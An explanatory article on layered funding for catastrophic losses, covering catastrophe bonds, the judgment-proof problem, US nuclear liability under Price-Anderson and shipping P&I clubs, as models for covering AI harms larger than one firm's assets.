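# Catastrophe bonds and layered funding for AI harms larger than one firm's assets

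## Why one firm's assets run out, and how funding layers work

Layered funding is a way to pay for losses too large for any one payer. Several sources of money, together usually called a coverage tower, are arranged in a fixed order, and each pays only after the loss has used up the one below it. The bottom layer is normally money from the firm that caused the harm. Above it there may be an industry mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures. Next may come catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs. At the top there may be a state backstop, a government's explicit or merely assumed commitment to pay losses above the private layers.

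The nuclear and shipping industries already use versions of this. People now ask whether it could work for AI because a handful of companies are building systems that might do more damage than those companies could ever pay for, and because, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out, insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of that kind. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.)

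### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay a court award in full because the award exceeds its assets and insurance. Its victims are then not fully compensated, but the economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, was mostly interested in how this affects behavior before the accident. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as they would treat one of $30,000, since they cannot lose more than they have.

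Suppose a firm has assets of 10 (the unit doesn't matter), and its activity has a 1% chance of causing harm of 100 in a given year. A precaution costing 0.2 would cut that chance to 0.5%. The firm is under strict liability, so it owes damages for any accident it causes, however careful it was.

| | No precaution | Precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to society: care plus expected harm | 1% × 100 = 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.5% × 100 = 0.7 | Precaution |
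| Cost to the firm: care plus expected payment | 1% × 10 = 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.5% × 10 = 0.25 | No precaution |

The precaution costs 0.2 and reduces expected harm to society by 0.5, but it saves the firm only 0.05, so the firm does not take it. This can happen even if the firm is not reckless and knows all the probabilities.

The firm would start to take the precaution once its assets passed 40, because 0.5% of 40 is 0.2. So a judgment-proof firm, such as one with assets of 50 facing a harm of 100, can still have enough at stake to take this precaution. The more a precaution costs, the more a firm must have at stake to take it.

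Shavell also showed that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing. Taking care then removes the firm's whole expected payment instead of half of it, so in the example the asset threshold drops from 40 to 20, which is still more than a firm with assets of 10 has.

The firm also has the wrong incentive when deciding whether to carry out the activity at all. Suppose the activity is worth 0.5 to the firm. Even with the precaution, it costs society 0.7, so it should not go ahead. The firm goes ahead anyway because its own expected payment is only 0.1.

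Shavell's model assumes that care is effort, which leaves the firm's assets untouched. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reworked the analysis and found that the results differ when care costs money, because victims could otherwise have claimed the money spent on care. This makes care slightly cheaper for the firm. The difference hardly matters for rare accidents, and in the example the correction is 0.001.

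### Compensation and care can pull apart

Insurance puts money behind the firm's promise to pay, but that doesn't solve the whole problem. Shavell distinguished between compensating victims and giving the firm a reason to be careful. An arrangement can do either without the other.

If the firm takes no precaution, a fair premium for cover of 100 is 1 a year. Nine-tenths of that premium pays for losses the firm would not bear if it were uninsured, so it will not buy the cover voluntarily unless it is strongly averse to risk. This is the standard argument for making cover compulsory.

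The effect of compulsory cover on safety depends on whether the insurer can check for the precaution. If it can, it will charge 1 without the precaution and 0.5 with it, so the firm will spend 0.2 on the precaution to save 0.5 on the premium. If it cannot, the premium is the same either way, and full cover removes the firm's reason to take care. Shavell's example was an electric utility with a net worth of $200 million and a compulsory $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. Without the policy, the utility has $200 million at stake and might pay for extra inspections and better training. With it, the utility might skip both wherever the insurer would not notice.

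Partial cover can cause this damage too. Suppose the firm in the example has assets of 50. Uninsured, it takes the precaution, which costs 0.2 and reduces its expected loss by 0.25. If a law then requires it to buy cover for all losses above the first 10, from an insurer that cannot observe its care, the firm's stake falls from 50 to 10. The precaution now saves it only 0.05, so it stops taking it. Victims of an accident receive 100 instead of 50, but accidents happen twice as often.

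For a firm that only ever had 10, the same cover would do much less harm, because the firm would lose 10 with or without it. How much harm the cover does therefore depends a good deal on where the outside money starts relative to what the firm owns. Even here, the cover slightly reduces what the firm has to lose, because the premium comes out of its assets, as Shavell (2005) showed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose.

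Shavell's 2005 article compared compulsory insurance with a requirement to hold a minimum of assets. The best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they cannot, an asset requirement may be better because it never dilutes incentives. But it also shuts out parties who lack the assets even though their activity is worth the risk, and this problem grows with the size of the harm. If the worst case is large enough, requiring AI developers to own enough to pay for it would amount to a ban.

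People have long disagreed about how well insurers monitor their policyholders. Insurers can use deductibles that leave the policyholder with part of the loss, premiums that vary with risk, inspections, and refusal to insure at all. Trout argues that these tools can more than offset the carelessness that insurance causes, particularly for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's own customers. But he also records cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win market share or encouraged box-checking. A firm that expects a government bailout may also take less care, because the bailout would limit its losses as insurance does, and the firm pays no premium for it. Economists call this charity hazard.

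### One loss, carried up a tower

Every layer has an attachment point, the size of loss at which it starts to pay, and an exhaustion point, the size of loss at which it has paid all it can. For a loss L, a layer with attachment point A and exhaustion point E pays

min( max(L − A, 0), E − A ).

The layer pays nothing until losses reach A, then pays one for one until they reach E, and pays nothing more after that. Here is a small invented tower for the harm of 100.

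| Layer | Attachment point | Exhaustion point | Pays on a loss of 55 | Pays on a loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own collateral | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Industry mutual | 10 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Catastrophe bond | 40 | 60 | 15 | 20 |
| State backstop | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

If the loss is 55, the firm pays its 10 first, the mutual pays its full 30, and the bond pays the remaining 15, so its investors keep 5 of their 20. The state pays nothing. A loss of 130 would exhaust every layer and leave 30 unpaid.

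In real towers, several payers can share a layer. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022) describes a tower for an imaginary home insurer on the coast. The insurer bears the first $100 million of losses itself. A reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) covers the next $700 million. Between $800 million and $1 billion, a catastrophe bond covers 60% of the loss and reinsurance covers the other 40%. So a $900 million loss costs the insurer $100 million, the lower reinsurance layer $700 million, the bond $60 million and the upper reinsurance layer $40 million. The insurer also bears any loss above $1 billion. A judgment-proof firm could not pay that excess, so the victims would bear it.

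The bond is near the top of that tower because it is expensive to set up, which rules out small amounts, and usually pays out only once, which makes it a poor fit for frequent losses. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, sponsors are more likely to consider bonds for events expected once in 50 to 100 years.

### Money set aside and money promised

The table does not show which layers are funded in advance and which are promises to pay, a difference that matters a great deal after a disaster. The firm's collateral and the bond's principal are funded, meaning the money is in an account before anything goes wrong. The mutual in this example relies on retrospective assessments, which are payments that members promise to make after a loss, up to an agreed maximum. The state backstop is also a promise. Ordinary reinsurance is too, to a degree, since even a highly rated reinsurer might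 fail to pay.

Promises to pay cost little until an accident happens, because nobody has to set aside 30 for decades against an accident that may never happen. Funded layers are expensive because the money does have to be set aside, and investors want to be paid every year for leaving it where it can be lost.

A promise to pay is worth only what the people who made it can pay when it falls due. Suppose the mutual has six members who have each promised 5. An accident at one firm frightens customers away from all of them, and two go bankrupt. The mutual collects 20 instead of 30. The bond above still attaches at 40, which leaves a gap of 10 that no other layer has agreed to cover. This is a correlated loss, one that hits many firms or investments at once because of a shared cause. An industry mutual is almost inevitably exposed to such losses because its members are all in the same industry.

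Funded layers have failed too, though less often. Before 2008, many catastrophe bonds relied on an investment bank to guarantee the value of their collateral. Lehman Brothers guaranteed the collateral for four of them when it collapsed. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) records that nobody issued a new bond between September 2008 and January 2009, while market participants worked out safer structures. Most deals since then have put the collateral into US Treasury money market funds.

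### How a catastrophe bond works

In 1992, Hurricane Andrew caused $15.5 billion of insured losses in the United States and caused eight insurance companies to fail. The surviving insurers wanted capital from outside their industry, and in 1997 insurers sold the first catastrophe bonds. By the end of June 2026, investors held $65.6 billion of these bonds, according to the *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) from Artemis, a publication that tracks the market.

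The Chicago Fed explains the mechanics through a bond that went badly for its investors, which makes it a good one to follow.

The sponsor is whoever buys the protection. Here it was American Family Mutual, a US insurer worried about tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. In November 2010, Mariah Re issued the bond on its behalf. Mariah Re was a special purpose vehicle, a company that acts as the go-between for one deal by selling protection to the sponsor and bonds to investors.

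Investors paid $100 million for the bonds, and Mariah Re put the money in a Treasury money market fund as collateral. American Family paid Mariah Re a premium of $6.25 million a year. The investors' coupon, or regular interest payment, was that premium plus whatever the fund earned.

The contract set the trigger, the condition that releases the principal. If the US insurance industry's total estimated losses from such storms passed $825 million, American Family would receive a dollar for each further dollar of loss, up to $100 million. The attachment point was $825 million and the exhaustion point was $925 million. If losses had stayed below $825 million for three years, the investors would have gotten their $100 million back.

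In April and May 2011, 983 tornadoes touched down across the country. By the end of October, AIR Worldwide, the independent modelling firm counting the losses, had reached a total of $836.6 million, which meant investors would lose $11.6 million. Four weeks later, AIR reclassified a Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". Its method gave more weight to losses in metropolitan areas, so the total rose to $954.6 million. This was past the exhaustion point, so American Family received the whole $100 million.

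Investors price such a bond using a few standard numbers. The bond in the invented tower has a principal of 20 and covers losses from 40 to 60. Suppose a modelling firm estimates a 1% yearly chance of a loss above 60, which would take all the principal, and another 1% chance of a loss of 50, which would take half. The yearly chance of losing any principal is then 2%. The expected loss, the share of principal that investors lose in an average year according to the model, is 1% plus 0.5%, or 1.5%.

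The risk spread is the yearly payment to investors above the interest earned on the collateral. It was 6.25% for Mariah Re and is 6% for the invented bond. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss, which here is 4. The sponsor pays 1.2 a year for protection that pays out an average of 0.3 a year.

On average, the sponsor pays far more than it gets back, in exchange for having the money in the rare year when it needs it. But the multiple is only as reliable as the expected loss used to calculate it, which is a model's estimate. If the true chances of a loss were four times the modelled ones, the investors in this example would earn nothing on average for taking the risk.

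A bond may also give a firm only a weak incentive to stay careful, because bonds usually run for several years at a price agreed at the start. Sponsors like knowing what they will pay, but a sponsor that becomes careless in the second year may keep paying the price it got for being careful in the first. Some contracts reset their terms each year within set limits, for instance by moving the attachment point when the sponsor's business has grown, so some link between a sponsor's care and its terms may remain.

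### Choosing a trigger

Mariah Re's payout did not depend on American Family's own losses. The insurer could have had small tornado losses and still collected, or had large losses in a year when the industry total stayed below the trigger and received nothing. The chance of such a mismatch between payout and loss is called basis risk.

An indemnity trigger pays according to the sponsor's actual losses, which nearly eliminates basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match those losses. But the claims must be settled and verified first, and the Chicago Fed found that bonds of this type took two to three years on average to pay out. An industry-loss index, like Mariah Re's, uses an outside estimate of the whole industry's losses. A parametric trigger uses a measurement of the event instead of losses, such as an earthquake's magnitude or a hurricane's wind speed.

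| Trigger | What releases the principal | Basis risk for the sponsor | Average time to pay | Share of bonds sold, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses | Lowest | Two to three years | 81% |
| Industry-loss index | Estimated losses of the whole industry | Higher | About three months | 15% |
| Parametric | A physical measurement of the event | Highest | About three months | Just over 3% |

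The payment times come from the Chicago Fed and the market shares from Artemis. A fourth type, the modelled-loss trigger, feeds the details of the actual event into a computer model of the sponsor's portfolio and pays based on the estimated loss. It avoids the wait for claims but requires trusting the model.

Reinsurers can accept a trigger based on an industry index because their business is spread across the industry. Governments that need cash for relief work tend to prefer parametric triggers. After Hurricane Matthew in 2016, the Caribbean's shared insurance facility, which has used parametric bonds, paid Haiti a little over $20 million within 14 days. Investors find indemnity triggers the hardest to assess because they need to understand how the sponsor chooses its customers and handles its claims.

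Indemnity bonds also have a time limit, which is a bigger problem for lawsuits than for hurricanes. Bond investors want a definite end date, so these contracts normally force a final settlement after the last period of cover and any agreed extension, even if claims are still open. Losses that emerge later may be unrecoverable. Hurricane damage is usually clear soon after the storm, but a court may need many years to decide who owes what for a new kind of accident.

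Medina and Wei (2026), in *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk*, criticise bonds that pay out in full at a single threshold. If the invented bond paid all 20 at a loss of 40, a sponsor with claims of 39.9 would receive nothing, and would gain 20 by finding another 0.1. That invites disputes and gives the sponsor a reason to let losses grow. Medina and Wei propose that the payout should never rise faster than the loss. They prove that, among all designs that obey this rule, the best one for sponsors with a wide range of attitudes to risk is the plain layer described above, which pays one for one between an attachment point and an exhaustion point.

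A one-for-one payout reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mariah Re paid one for one, yet relabelling a single storm still moved $88.4 million from the investors to the sponsor.

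## Nuclear power: private insurance, shared assessments and the state

The United States has had layered coverage for nuclear accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies three years earlier, but an accident could have led to claims far above the insurance anyone would sell. Utilities and their suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the industry unless it limited their liability.

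The Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Private insurers pooled their money to cover the first $60 million, and the government promised the other $500 million, almost nine-tenths of the total.

A draft report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduced with its chairman's edits in Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021), describes how industry funding replaced the government's share of accident coverage. From 1965, each extra dollar of private insurance reduced the government's share by a dollar. In 1975, Congress added a layer of retrospective assessments, under which the owners of large reactors promised to pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any one of them. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these promises were worth $400 million and the private policy was worth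 $160 million. Together they reached the $560 million cap, and the government's share fell to zero.

In 1988, Congress raised the maximum assessment to $63 million per reactor, which increased total coverage to about $7.3 billion without restoring the government's share.

### The tower today

The figures below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in July 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

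| Layer | Attachment point | Exhaustion point | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary policy | 0 | $500 million | A pool of private insurers |
| Retrospective assessments | $500 million | $15.5 billion | The owners of 95 reactors |
| 5% surcharge on the assessments | $15.5 billion | $16.3 billion | The same owners |
| Anything higher | $16.3 billion | None set | Nobody, unless Congress acts |

An insurance pool called American Nuclear Insurers provides the primary policy. The law requires reactor owners to buy as much cover as private insurers will sell, so the NRC raised the requirement from $450 million to $500 million in its *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. With no other costs, the pool would break even at that price if each site had an accident that used up the whole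 policy about once every 450 years.

The second layer is an industry mutual in all but name. Its size is the maximum assessment per reactor times the number of reactors:

$158.026 million × 95 = about $15.0 billion.

The 95 reactors are the 94 in operation and a closed one in California that still takes part. The surcharge is at most $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all. It applies only if a court finds that claims may exceed the other two layers.

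The assessment is the same for every reactor, including the one that had the accident, so an operator with a single reactor would pay about 1% of whatever this layer pays out. Sharing the cost is good for victims, but it gives the operator little reason to be careful, which is the gap between compensation and care that Shavell described. The operator would still lose its plant, and perhaps its license. The other owners have a reason to watch it, since its mistake could cost them up to $166 million for each reactor they own.

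The layer of shared assessments shrinks when reactors retire. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020, and each one that leaves the scheme reduces the layer by $158 million. New reactors may not make up the difference, because those under 100 megawatts do not have to join. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, which would need a primary policy of at most $74 million. The federal government would pay claims above that policy up to the old limit of $560 million, although it stopped providing this layer for large reactors forty years ago.

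Because of these new designs, the NRC advised Congress in 2021 to extend the Act for only ten years instead of the usual twenty, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024, Congress extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065.

The law is much less clear about compensation above $16.3 billion. In 1975, Congress committed to reviewing any accident that exceeded the cap and doing whatever it thought necessary to protect the public. In 1988, it described the goal as "full and prompt compensation" for all valid claims and directed the president to send it a compensation plan with suggested funding sources. But the law sets aside no money for this state backstop and does not specify where the money would come from.

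### Seven yearly payments

The second layer is the reactor owners' promise to pay, and the law limits how much they must pay each year. The NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set the maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor in total and $24,714,000 per reactor in any one year. At the yearly maximum, a full assessment would take seven annual payments, the last smaller than the others, and the owners of all 95 reactors would together pay about $2.35 billion a year.

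| Total claims | Owed by reactor owners, after the primary policy | Yearly payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 1 |
| $5 billion | $4.5 billion | 2 |
| $10 billion | $9.5 billion | 5 |
| $15.5 billion | $15.0 billion | 7 |

Payment under this system is slow for a family that has lost its house, and courts could slow it further. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, it must approve a plan for dividing the money before payments can go much beyond 15% of the total, or about $2.4 billion. This stops the first claimants from taking everything, but later claimants have to wait.

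The yearly limit exists because the owners might not be able to pay faster. In Hanson's draft, a study of selected owners' accounts put the highest yearly assessment they could afford at between $20 million and $50 million. Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The current limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range.

The study also used accounts from an ordinary year, but a severe accident might lead regulators to close other reactors of the same design. Their owners would then owe the assessment just as they lost the income to pay it. The hypothetical mutual in the previous section lost part of its funds to the same kind of correlated loss. If the owners of ten reactors defaulted, the layer would lose about $1.6 billion.

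### One party to sue, and less to prove

A reactor accident could be the fault of the operator, the designer, a parts manufacturer or a maintenance contractor. Without a special rule, victims would have to work out which of them to sue, and each company would need its own insurance against the same accident.

Price-Anderson deals with this by channelling liability. The operator must pay, and its cover extends to anyone else who is legally responsible. Victims can bring their claims to the operator alone. Insurers know that one accident will produce one set of claims on one tower, so they can commit more money to it. All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

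The disadvantage is that a supplier whose faulty part causes a meltdown may have very little of its own money at stake, so any pressure on suppliers to be careful has to come from operators and regulators.

Channelling has also failed to reassure some lenders. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that a $40 billion plan for Japan to help fund reactors in Tennessee and Alabama had stalled because Japanese lenders feared liability for a meltdown. US officials had told the lenders they would not be liable but had not put this in writing, according to the summary in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

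The other special rule is the waiver of defences, which Congress added in 1966. It applies when the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning that a substantial release of radiation beyond the site has caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage outside it. The operator then cannot argue that it took proper care, that the victim was partly at fault, or that the victim had accepted the risk. Victims only have to show that they suffered an injury or damage, what it cost them, and that the release caused it.

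That last requirement can be very hard to meet. A cancer may appear decades after an accident, and it may be impossible to tell from the tumor what caused it. The 1966 rule protected claims from time limits for only ten years after the accident. Congress extended this to twenty years in 1975 and removed the cutoff in 1988, so victims now have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury and its cause. Catastrophe bond investors would find it difficult to accept a commitment with no fixed end date.

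The waiver matters less now because almost all states have adopted strict liability for nuclear accidents, so victims there usually don't need to prove fault even without it.

### Three Mile Island

The scheme's biggest test so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The primary policy then provided $140 million in coverage.

Insurance adjusters were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area around Three Mile Island. They advanced money for living expenses and asked people to return what they did not spend. Some people did, returning several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

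Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident, including $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. This was roughly half of the primary policy. Cleaning up the reactor cost far more, about $973 million over 12 years, but Price-Anderson doesn't cover the owner's own losses.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that the bottom layer works, but it provides little evidence about the layers above it. According to the Congressional Research Service, no US accident has cost more than the primary policy, so nobody has yet had to collect a large assessment from the country's reactor owners. From 1957 to 2018, American Nuclear Insurers paid about $522 million for all claims and expenses, slightly more than the limit of one site's policy today.

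### A mutual that inspects its members

The NRC worried that an owner that could not afford the cleanup might leave a damaged reactor in a dangerous state. It therefore began to require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating the plant. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a utility-owned mutual, currently sells this cover. NEIL can charge its members extra premiums after a large loss, up to a maximum.

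*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) discusses NEIL because it does more than pay claims. NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. INPO normally keeps its findings private, but when one utility ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

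American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the primary policy, also sends engineers to inspect each site and adds a surcharge to the premium where they find problems. Trout (2025) reported that these surcharges correlate with the NRC's own assessments and with INPO's safety index, even though INPO normally keeps the index private. He concluded that the insurers successfully price the nuclear risk they bear.

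The correlation suggests that the engineers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one. It is harder to know whether the overall price is right, because no insurer has ever paid a full primary policy. Trout cites commentators who think INPO is very effective. But its members also answer to the NRC, which can fine them or shut them down, so it is hard to tell how much INPO achieved by itself.

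Still, nuclear insurers have more reason to work on safety than most insurers do. An insurer that pays for safety research usually helps its competitors as much as itself, and one that makes tough demands may lose customers. Trout points out that neither problem arises when insurers pool their money and the law requires everyone to buy the cover. He would like a similar arrangement for AI developers.

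NEIL's members also share more than an insurer. Trout lists peer pressure, the threat of new regulation, and the knowledge that one bad accident could turn the public against all of them. This shared risk is the same correlation that weakens a mutual after an accident, but members' awareness of it may also make an accident less likely.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami struck the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors released radiation. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant.

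Unlike US law, Japanese law set no limit on what TEPCO owed, but the insurance it required was small compared with what a severe accident could cost. On paper, unlimited liability was much tougher on the operator than a cap.

The costs soon exceeded the insurance and then what TEPCO itself could pay. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Hanson's draft puts the damages from the accident at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars, which appears to include cleaning up the plant. By either estimate, TEPCO was judgment-proof, and although its liability was unlimited, it could pay only up to the value of its assets.

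The Japanese government then created a compensation body to keep the payments going. State money passes through it to TEPCO, which pays the victims. The body collects levies from TEPCO and from Japan's other nuclear utilities, which had nothing to do with the accident. In effect, Japan set up an industry mutual and a state backstop after the loss had already occurred.

American reactor owners have agreed in advance to share the cost of such an accident, and they know the most they could owe. But their combined insurance and assessments would not have covered Fukushima either. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one US site had accidents together, the limit would be $47.8 billion, from the $500 million primary policy and three full sets of assessments with surcharges. That is about half of the lower estimate for Fukushima and a quarter of the higher one.

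Even $47.8 billion may be an overestimate. It applies only if the disaster counts as three separate incidents. The yearly limit on assessments also applies to each incident, so owners could then owe about $74 million a year per reactor, well above the $50 million at which the NRC's study projected that some would struggle. If a court ruled the disaster a single incident, the limit would be $16.3 billion.

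The NRC considers an accident like Fukushima unlikely in the United States, where it has required extra safety measures since 2011. But its own figures show that a smaller accident could also exceed the cap. Reactor owners must model severe accidents when they renew their licenses. Hanson's draft lists the most extreme case from each study, with off-site economic costs ranging from about $6 billion to $57 billion.

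*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on AI liability, concludes from nuclear disasters that only governments can reliably compensate victims in full once claims exceed what private parties can pay. Japan's experience fits this conclusion, although the Japanese government is also recovering money from the industry. A state can pay quickly because it can borrow, and then decide over many years who should bear the cost.

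### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say the cap is a hidden subsidy. Reactor owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents, so nuclear electricity looks cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that the act guarantees victims a source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might provide much later or not at all.

A rough calculation shows how large the subsidy might be. The worst modelled accident in the NRC's collection would cost $56.8 billion, which is $40.5 billion above the cap. The NRC puts the chance of damage to a reactor core at about 5% over ten years. That figure must be for the whole fleet, which implies about 1 in 19,000 a year for a single reactor. If every accident that damaged a core were as bad as the worst one, the uncovered loss would average about $2.2 million per reactor per year, or twice the premium for the primary policy at a site with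 one reactor.

Very few accidents would be that bad. Three Mile Island damaged a core and led to $71 million in claims. If only one in ten accidents were that bad, the average loss would be about $220,000. But an accident on the scale of the higher Fukushima estimate would leave more than four times as much above the cap. An insurer would also charge more than the average loss for such cover, as catastrophe bond investors do, so the owners may be saving several times the average.

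Economists have run into the same difficulty in estimating the subsidy. Dubin and Rothwell used the premiums insurers charged for the cover they did sell to estimate what cover above the cap would cost. Heyes and Liston-Heyes later corrected the calculation and got a much smaller figure. Both estimates had to extrapolate from prices for fairly small losses to losses that nobody had ever insured, and a modest change in the method of extrapolation can change the answer a great deal.

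The industry replies that the scheme has cost the government almost nothing. Hanson's draft calls the cost to the public negligible. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, went further in a briefing quoted in World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted*, saying that the insurance came "at no cost to the public or the government". According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, the government has made a modest profit.

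The liability cap can still be a subsidy even though the government has paid little, just as free insurance is valuable to a homeowner whose house never burns down. Government payments have been small because no US accident has come near the cap. If an accident ever exceeds it, either taxpayers or the victims will have to bear the remaining losses.

Trout has a better argument for the cap. Even without it, a utility would pay only until it went bankrupt, as TEPCO's case shows, so removing the cap would not make owners pay for the worst accidents. A cap set well above what one owner could pay, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, can leave victims better off than unlimited liability for an owner that goes bankrupt. The cap is therefore a smaller subsidy than a comparison with full payment suggests, but it is still a subsidy, because a large utility could lose its whole business without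 a cap, while under Price-Anderson it owes only its premiums and its share of the assessments. The companies seem to think the cap is worth a lot, since they repeatedly told Congress from 1957 to 2005 that they would probably leave the industry without one.

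## Shipping: mutual clubs that bill their members after a loss

Shipowners pay for one another's accidents every year, whereas American reactor owners have promised to share the cost of an accident but have never had to pay a large assessment. Shipowners share these costs through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, industry mutuals that insure a shipowner's liability to others for harms such as injured crew, lost cargo and damaged property.

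The clubs began because ordinary insurers did not want the business. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces them to the British Merchant Shipping Act of 1854, which exposed shipowners to large claims that nobody had enough claims history to price. Owners founded the first club a year later. The 12 clubs in the International Group of P&I Clubs now cover more than 85% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to PortNews' *Chinese P&I insurer bids to become International Group's 13th club*.

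### How a club bills its members

A club belongs to its members and has no outside shareholders to raise money from. Each year it estimates what it will need and charges every member an advance call. Members of West P&I, one of the 12 clubs, pay the estimated total in four equal instalments. If claims are worse than expected, a club can charge a supplementary call, which members owe even if their own ships had no accidents.

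An owner who wants to leave can pay a release call to avoid later supplementary calls. West set its release call for the 2026/27 policy year at 15% of the estimated call. An owner with an estimated call of $400,000 would pay four instalments of $100,000, plus $60,000 to leave.

The Shipowners' Club, another of the mutuals, reports that owners who move to a commercial insurer with a fixed premium often say they did so to avoid the risk of extra bills.

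### The tower in 2026/27

Gard is the largest of the clubs. Its *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year arranged through the International Group* (2025) gives the current layers.

| Layer | Attachment point | Exhaustion point | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club retention | 0 | $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| Shared pool | $10 million | $100 million | All 12 clubs |
| Market reinsurance | $100 million | $2.35 billion | Mostly commercial reinsurers |
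| Collective overspill cover | $2.35 billion | $3.35 billion | Commercial reinsurers |
| Overspill call | $3.35 billion | Depends on the ships insured | Members of all 12 clubs |

A club's share of pool claims depends partly on its record. West paid 7.63% of other clubs' pool claims in the year to February 2026. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) attributes this low share to the club's recent good performance.

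Owners pay for the reinsurance by the ton. The 2026 rate for container ships is $1.0237 per gross ton, so the owner of a 100,000-ton ship pays about $102,000 a year. The clubs adjust rates to the claims history of each type of ship, so the container ship rate rose 15% from 2025, while the rate for tankers carrying crude and other persistent oils fell 8%.

An overspill call is a charge on the ships in all the clubs, made after a loss. The clubs buy collective overspill cover so that they don't have to bill members for the first $1 billion above the main reinsurance.

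Gard's *Rules on Overspill Claims and Overspill Calls and related matters* cap what an owner can owe per ship for one claim at 2.5% of the ship's property limit under a 1976 treaty. The treaty lets shipowners limit their liability for an accident to an amount based on the ship's tonnage. The owner of a ship with a $20 million limit could owe at most $500,000. This maximum is higher for larger ships, whereas reactor owners all owe the same maximum per reactor.

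These individual caps add up to a ceiling for the whole group. In 1999, the ceiling on overspill calls was about $2.22 billion, of which West's members would have owed $167 million (West P&I, *Overspill Call Protection (1999)*). Afroze puts the ultimate backstop at about $9 billion today.

The calls may not raise enough to pay the whole claim. Under Gard's rules, the club has to pay the overspill part of a claim only as it collects the calls. If some members cannot pay, the payout shrinks, and the other members do not make up the difference. The owner that caused the accident has to pay the rest, and if it lacks the assets, its victims are not fully compensated.

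Gard can demand a guarantee from members who leave while a very large claim is open, and can withhold payment on all their other claims until they provide one. A policy year normally closes to overspill calls after three years, but if a huge claim from that year appears later, the club can bill the ships insured in a later year, including some it did not insure when the accident happened. This makes a mutual better suited than a catastrophe bond to claims that take years to emerge.

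### The Dali's claim

On March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers and halting shipping at the port.

Early market estimates put the insured loss at $1.5 billion. It has since passed $2.8 billion, the largest marine insurance loss on record, compared with roughly $1.6 billion for the cruise ship Costa Concordia in 2012, according to Howden Re's *The Baltimore Bridge settlement*. The tower was slightly shorter in 2024/25. The layers below come from the International Group of P&I Clubs.

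| Layer in 2024/25 | Attachment point | Exhaustion point | Pays on a claim of $2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club retention | 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Shared pool | $10 million | $100 million | $90 million |
| Market reinsurance | $100 million | $2.1 billion | $2 billion |
| Collective overspill cover | $2.1 billion | $3.1 billion | $700 million |
| Overspill call | $3.1 billion | Depends on the ships insured | 0 |

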